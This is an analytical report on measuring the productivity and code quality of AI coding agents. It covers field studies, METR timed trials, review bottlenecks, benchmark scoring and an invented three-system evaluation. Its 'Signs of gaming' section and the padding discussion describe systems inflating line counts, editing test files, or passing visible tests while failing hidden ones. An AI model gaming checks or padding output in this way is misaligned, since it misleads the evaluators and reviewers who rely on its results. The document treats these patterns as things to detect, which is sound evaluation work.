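| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

The close match for autocomplete is only weak support for the model, since the researchers chose two parameters to fit five measurements. For interactive agents, the model predicts only about 30% to 50% of the measured increases. In this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, so something else must have produced the rest of the measured 20% increase. The researchers attribute the rest to agents also helping with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer. This is plausible, but they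 did not observe that help separately, so the agent results don't independently test the 0.25.

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and the exercise suggestive, which seems right. The estimate describes how autocomplete users worked in 2022 and may not hold for a team whose agents write, test and review code. Demirer and colleagues also expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

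### Resolved issues inside companies

Public GitHub projects leave out most commercial software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. The August version covers about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program teams use to track their work.

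Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them or never did. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the tools. They argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials took, which need not be related to a firm's growth. However, a firm might still have rushed approval because it was about to start a big project.

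After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are far smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at an adopting firm, including people who hardly used the tools. Firms did not resolve significantly more Jira issues or "epics", Jira's name for whole features or projects. In these data, issues close when the work goes live. The estimates ruled out a rise in output above 12%, but a rise of 5% or 10%, which many companies would value, is still possible.

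A count of issues would miss progress if teams had used AI to take on bigger ones. Chen and Stratton therefore trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average prediction. This check would also have caught teams splitting work into smaller issues, because the average would have fallen. It can't detect a change in how much each issue matters to customers.

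Review took longer, a larger share of code changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled.

A newer version of the paper gives a more favorable result for finished work. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the revision of November 14, which covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026:

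| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments | More | +38.6% per change |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the 12% that the August version ruled out. Anyone who cites the study as proof that agents produce more code but no more finished work is therefore relying on a result that has since been revised. Resolved issues still rose less than a third as much as lines of code. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the newer data.

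### Why finished work grew less than code

One possible reason is padding. GitHub had 8.4 times as many lines but only 1.65 times as many pull requests, or about five times as many lines per pull request, which is consistent with padding. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that agents are known to write more verbose code, which would inflate the counts of lines and files. But padding can't explain why pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%, since longer code does not add pull requests. Splitting work into smaller pull requests could explain that gap, though the researchers point out that commits did not get smaller.

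There was much less room for padding at Chen and Stratton's firms. If lines rise by 30% and pull requests by 23%, the average pull request grows by about 6%, and Pipeline Mag describes its size as flat. Unless each pull request did less than before, padding can account for only a small part of the rise in lines. Jellyfish has separately reported that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code than others, which might be padding, extra tests or bigger tasks. Neither field study examined what the additional lines did, so neither shows that they were verbose.

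Agents may also produce weaker first drafts, which reviewers then send back. This would explain why pull requests of about the same size drew more comments and more requests for changes, and it fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject many AI patches that pass the tests. But stricter reviewers would also leave more comments and request more changes. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company that had had outages from AI-generated commits and now required a senior colleague to approve such code. A blind review of drafts from before and after adoption could separate the two explanations, because the same reviewers would apply the same standard to both.

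Even excellent drafts have to wait if few people can approve them. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer whose project had only one approver, who could review the work about once a week. Approvers are hard to replace. According to Woodruff's summary, somebody already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms picked reviewers at random. Hiring more programmers doesn't help much until they know the code.

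AI review has not clearly solved the problem either. Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Overloaded people may be more likely to use AI review, which would hide some benefit. Respondents also complained about the size of pull requests and about authors who did not take responsibility for their code.

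A company can keep up with a larger volume of code by reviewing it less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a firm that ordered its developers to double their output and judged success by merged pull requests. The gain took ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The number of merged changes that had to be undone or repaired stayed flat, so the reduced human attention had done no visible harm. But a manager who looked only at merged pull requests would not have learned that people had largely stopped discussing the code.

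The firms Chen and Stratton studied reacted differently, with slower reviews and more comments. According to Woodruff, the economists estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. In their simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Any five-year projection about AI is uncertain, but the difference between the two figures shows how much the result depends on the speed of review.

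The benefits may also take time to appear. Projects take months to finish, and in Demirer and colleagues' data the effect on releases built up gradually. Companies may also need to change how they work before they benefit. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. When Jellyfish discussed an early version of Chen and Stratton's results, it also suggested that there might be a lag, or that firms might be using AI mostly on low-risk maintenance. Anthropic and Jellyfish both sell products to firms that are waiting for such benefits.

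A lag could explain the larger effect on resolved issues in the November version, but so could better models. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits shrank and then leveled off as they became more experienced, before jumping when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth to better models. A fairer test would compare results from the same month for firms that adopted early and firms that adopted late, since both would have the same models but different amounts of experience.

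A review bottleneck has the most direct support of these explanations, because Chen and Stratton measured the delays. Weaker drafts probably contribute to the bottleneck, since a reviewer who has to send a change back twice has less time for the next one. Padding could explain much of the large rise in lines on GitHub, but little of what happened after the pull requests were opened.

### Timing the same task

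Counts of finished work can be hard to compare because two pieces of work may not be equal. A timed experiment avoids this problem by fixing the task and measuring how long it takes with and without AI. If a program randomly chooses which tasks are done with AI, the two groups of tasks should be equally difficult on average.

METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result is still a good reason not to trust developers' impressions of their own speed, but it is weak evidence about current agents because the tools tested are now more than a year and a half old.

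METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

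METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

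Leaving tasks out of an experiment can change how much time AI appears to save. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it and 2 hours each with it. The full list takes 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, the remaining eight take 40 hours either way, and AI appears to save no time.

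The time a task takes has also become harder to measure. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long the task had taken. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had AI, so the work was not quite the same. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Leaving out unfinished tasks can hide the cases in which AI helped most.

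METR is considering several other designs. It could give developers fixed tasks, so that they can't hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand. It could also run shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, so that fewer people refuse. A third option is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then be less selective about tasks, but METR would need more of them to detect the same effect, and the design would deter even more of those who depend on AI.

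Fixed tasks work well for comparing two coding agents, because the evaluator can assign any task to either one. The evaluator should choose the tasks before seeing what either agent can do, and for each task record both the hours from start to finish and the hours people spent giving instructions, checking and correcting. An agent that runs overnight and needs 10 minutes of attention may be a better choice than one that finishes in an hour but needs a programmer to watch it throughout. The clock should run until a reviewer would merge the result, so that the time includes any repairs to the first draft.

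Time saved on fixed tasks can still overstate what a company gains, because people with AI help also take on work that was not worth doing before. In a survey from May by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of that work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

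## Combining the measures in one evaluation

When systems are compared on pass rates, warnings, reviewers' verdicts and line counts, a different system often does best on each measure. It helps to decide in advance which measure takes priority and which ones only describe the result.

### The order of work

The evaluator should first write down the decision that the evaluation will inform, such as which of three agents to buy for fixing bugs. The decision determines which tasks to use and when a task counts as finished. Writing it down also makes it harder to pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

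Correctness comes next, because a program that doesn't work can still score well on quality. *APEX-SWE* (2026), which grades code both with tests and against a list of quality criteria, reports that Kimi K2 Instruct earned 75.0% of the quality score on one group of tasks while passing only 18.3% of them. Kadam cites a more extreme case, in which practically empty output got a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, a formula based on lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and the number of operators and operands.

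The evaluator can then compare quality among the solutions that pass the tests, and ask maintainers which they would accept. Running the tests first saves the maintainers' time, but they still need to review the code. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Finally, the evaluator follows the accepted changes through to the chosen endpoint, such as a resolved issue or a release.

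The line count belongs next to these results as context and should earn no points.

### Three systems on 100 tasks

Here is an invented evaluation of three systems, each of which attempted the same 100 tasks once. Maintainers reviewed only the solutions that passed the tests.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 24,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Tasks passed | 58 | 64 | 49 |
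| Solutions accepted | 26 | 45 | 40 |
| Share of passing solutions accepted | 45% | 70% | 82% |
| Lines written per accepted solution | 923 | 200 | 125 |

A wrote 240 lines per task and B wrote 90, but B did better on the tests because many of A's lines either went into programs that failed or did nothing to help a program pass.

B also ranks first on acceptance, but A falls from second place to last. The maintainers rejected 32 of A's 58 passing solutions but only 9 of C's 49. Tests can't detect duplicated or badly organized code, so A's pass rate made it look much more useful than it was.

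If the evaluator ranks the systems by fewest lines per accepted solution, C comes first, although it finished five fewer tasks than B. This ratio doesn't measure how many tasks a system finished. A system that solved one task in 20 lines and submitted nothing for the other 99 would score 20 and beat all three.

The choice between B and C depends on how long a review takes and how much work an accepted solution saves. Let V be the hours of work that an accepted solution saves and R the hours that a review takes, and assume that a rejected solution saves nothing. Then B saves 45V − 64R hours and C saves 40V − 49R, so B is better when V is more than three times R. If a review takes half an hour, B is better when an accepted solution saves more than an hour and a half. C is better for smaller jobs because it wastes less of the reviewers' time. Line counts affect the calculation only if longer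 code takes longer to review.

### Comparing quality on the same tasks

The figures of 200 and 125 lines also exaggerate how wordy B is, because the two systems finished different sets of tasks. Suppose maintainers accepted both systems' solutions to 35 tasks, on which B averaged 55 lines and C 50. B's other 10 accepted solutions were for large tasks and averaged 300 lines, while C's other 5 were for small tasks and averaged 50. B's accepted solutions then average 109 lines and C's 50, even though B writes only 10% more code than C on the tasks that both finished.

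The same thing can happen to warnings, complexity and speed. A strong system solves hard tasks that a weak one fails, and the code for those tasks is often longer and more complicated, so a fair comparison uses only the tasks that every system solved.

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 185 short Python tasks in ten categories, from text processing to databases. Seven models attempted every task with two prompts, a standard one and one that also asked for secure code, giving 14 combinations of model and prompt. Each model received about half of the tests and could repair its program once if it failed them. The hidden half determined the grade. *CodeAssay* compares quality only on the 120 tasks that all 14 combinations solved.

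They reported logical lines as context rather than as a measure of quality. They also declined to calculate a combined score, on the grounds that "any weighting would encode a preference we cannot justify from the data". These are the results for five of the models, with the standard prompt except where the last column gives both:

| Model | Tasks passed | Style violations per 100 logical lines | The same, ignoring whitespace | Mean complexity | Logical lines, standard → security prompt |
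|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.3% | 20.10 | 4.26 | 4.93 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 16.85 | 4.64 | 4.80 | 16.4 → 18.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8% | 44.50 | 0.57 | 5.50 | 20.5 → 28.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.9% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 5.45 | 20.5 → 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 5.19 | 18.0 → 35.9 |

No model was best on every measure. GPT-4o wrote the least complex code of all seven models but failed 13% of the tasks. Haiku 4.5 had the most style violations, but nearly all of them were for spaces on blank lines, and without those it had the fourth fewest. Its rank in a combined score could have depended on those spaces.

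The security prompt made every model's programs longer and more complex, and doubled the length of Sonnet 5's, but it didn't significantly change any model's pass rate. The line count is useful context here because it gives evaluators a reason to check what the new lines do. Those lines may well be worth having, since the prompt told models to validate all inputs and CodeAssay has no tests designed to check whether a program is secure.

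Comparing systems on common tasks has a drawback, because the weakest system determines which tasks are left. The 120 tasks are probably easier than the other 65, so the results are weak evidence of how the models write code for hard problems. An evaluator with one weak system should also compare the strong ones in pairs, which leaves more tasks for each comparison.

The comparison can also confirm a surprising result. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of data-science code written by 16 models. Kimi-K2.5 solved only 40.2% of the tasks, against 66.9% for GPT-5.4, but had the highest average speed score on the tasks it solved. On the 131 tasks that six representative models all solved, Kimi-K2.5 still scored higher for speed than GPT-5.4, by 76.7% to 73.5%, so its lead over GPT-5.4 was not only due to solving tasks for which fast code is easy to write.

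### The case for a single score

A single score is easier to act on than five separate ones. A company choosing one agent has to weigh the measures against each other anyway, and a formula agreed in advance is easier to scrutinize than a manager's impression. Reinforcement learning also needs a single number to maximize. *FrontierRefactor* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make existing programs faster, provides a graded score to guide training but certifies success only by a strict pass-or-fail rule. This compromise is sensible because partial credit helps a model learn but is of little use to someone who needs a working program.

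A weighted average lets a good result on one measure make up for failure on another. *From Prompts to Performance* (Bantel, Strack and colleagues, 2026) graded programs that divide their work among many processor cores. Half of the score was for correctness, with partial credit for programs that a person could repair. The other half was for how well the program used additional cores, measured after any repairs. A program that needed major repairs got 0.25 for correctness, so with perfect use of the cores it would score 0.625 overall. It would rank above a program that worked immediately but got only 0.2 for its use of the cores, which would score 0.6.

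Some benchmarks, including FrontierCode, prevent this by making certain requirements compulsory. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) caps the score for some failures and sets it to zero for others. These rules affected about 10% of 3,495 runs. They lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall score by 2.9 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 3.7, but did not change the models' ranking. The rules matter more on individual tasks. On one, Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

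Compulsory requirements don't stop the rest of the formula from rewarding length. In the invented evaluation, B leads on both tests and acceptance, so any weighted average of those two puts B first. Suppose the evaluator adds a third component, "code quality", defined as 100 minus four times the number of static-analysis warnings per 100 lines:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
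| Tasks passed | 58 | 64 | 49 |
| Solutions accepted | 26 | 45 | 40 |
| Total warnings | 1,440 | 1,350 | 1,000 |
| Warnings per 100 lines | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| "Code quality" | 76 | 40 | 20 |
| Average of tests, acceptance and "code quality" | 53.3 | 49.7 | 36.3 |

A now has the highest average, although it has the most warnings, because the warnings are divided by lines of code and A has by far the most lines. If it wrote another 24,000 lines that did nothing and caused no warnings, its average would rise to 57.3. A reader who saw only the names of the three components would not guess that the score rewards length.

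An evaluator can check whether the combined score rewards length by padding the solutions, as in the padding test for model judges, and recalculating the score. The evaluator can also try several sets of weights. If the winner changes, the result depends on the weights, and the evaluator should be able to defend them. Publishing the components next to the total, as *COMPASS* (2025) does for correctness, efficiency and quality, lets readers apply their own weights.

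### Signs of gaming

Four patterns suggest that people or systems have adapted to the measures, though each can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lines rise but completed tasks do not | A migration, new tests or a large unfinished project | A random sample of recent changes, to see what would stop working without them |
| Duplicated code grows | Features that need to develop separately | The copied blocks, and any existing function that could have done the job |
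| Warnings per line fall as files grow | Cleaner new code | Total warnings on tasks that every version solved |
| Visible tests pass but hidden tests fail | Hidden tests that require something the task never mentioned | The failing programs, any edits to test files, and the hidden tests themselves |

For the first sign, a coverage tool can list the lines that never run during the tests. Some of these will be safeguards for rare errors, so somebody has to read them before deleting anything.

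Duplication is more worrying if people have also stopped reorganizing code. Kadam cites an analysis by the company GitClear in which the share of copied lines rose while the share of moved lines fell. Programmers move lines when they turn repeated code into a shared function, so an inspector should look at both figures.

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) show in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* that a rate per line can be misleading. They work for Sonar and ran its analyzer on five models' answers to the same 4,442 Java tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had the fewest issues per 1,000 lines, at 19.5, and OpenCoder-8B had the most, at 32.5. But Sonnet 4 wrote three times as many lines, so its code had more issues in total, 7,225 compared with 3,903. There is no suggestion of manipulation, but the pattern is a reason to check the totals as well.

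The study also reports 2.11 issues per passing task for Sonnet 4 and 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B. These figures match the number of issues in all programs, including failed ones, divided by the estimated number of passing programs. Counting only the issues in passing programs would be better.

A gap between visible and hidden tests can appear without deliberate special-casing. When GPT-4o-mini repaired programs that had failed CodeAssay's visible tests, four went from failing the hidden tests to passing them, but three went from passing to failing. Kadam had two Gemma models write several programs per task and kept the one that passed the visible tests with the fewest warnings. The chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of candidates grew. This looks like regressional Goodhart, since having more candidates gives more chances to pick one that passes the visible tests by luck.

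### What to publish

A published result should let a reader work out what the number means and whether to trust it. Here is what the entry for system B might look like, with invented details:

| Item | Entry for system B |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | 9,000 logical lines added in all 100 attempts, excluding tests and generated files |
| Task set | 100 bugs fixed in the company's own code from July to September 2026, chosen at random before the first run |
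| Attempts | One per task, with no repairs and a limit of 16,000 output tokens |
| Tests | Hidden from the system; they catch 75% of deliberately introduced faults |
| Reviewers | Three maintainers who did not know who wrote the code; they accepted 70% of human solutions |
| Cost | $1.40 and 25 minutes of human time per task |
| Uncertainty | Passed 64% (95% interval 54% to 73%); accepted 45% (36% to 55%) |

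Even a minor setting, such as the output token limit, can change an evaluation's results. In an earlier version of CodeAssay, five models had a limit of 1,024 output tokens, which cut off 36 answers. With a higher limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate under the security prompt rose from 83.8% to 91.4%, and asking for secure code no longer appeared to lower the pass rate.

Readers also need to know who checked the tests. For 135 of CodeAssay's tasks, Siddeeq and colleagues graded the same 1,890 programs with the tests from before and after their audit, and 170 verdicts changed. The average pass rate barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.2%, but with the standard prompt the gap between the best and worst models' pass rates roughly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

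An evaluation should report the number of attempts together with the cost, because gains from extra attempts can easily be mistaken for gains from a better method. Using one model, Kadam tested 66 published techniques for improving generated code. Of these, 51 improved on a single ordinary attempt, but only one clearly beat choosing the best of about four ordinary attempts, and one success in 66 could easily be luck. Lu and colleagues run each model five times at every reasoning effort setting and report the best average, which gives models with more settings more chances of a lucky result.

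A direct comparison of two systems is more useful for judging uncertainty than a separate interval for each. Siddeeq and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which ignores the tasks on which both systems had the same result and measures how unevenly the rest are split. In the invented evaluation, maintainers accepted 45 solutions from B and 26 from A. Even if the two systems had no accepted tasks in common, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time.

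B's lead of five accepted solutions over C is much weaker evidence of a real difference. Even in the strongest case, where B succeeded on every task that C did and on five more, chance would produce a 5-to-0 split in one direction or the other about 6% of the time. With any other overlap, the evidence is weaker still. A company choosing between B and C should therefore run more tasks or choose based on the cost of reviews.
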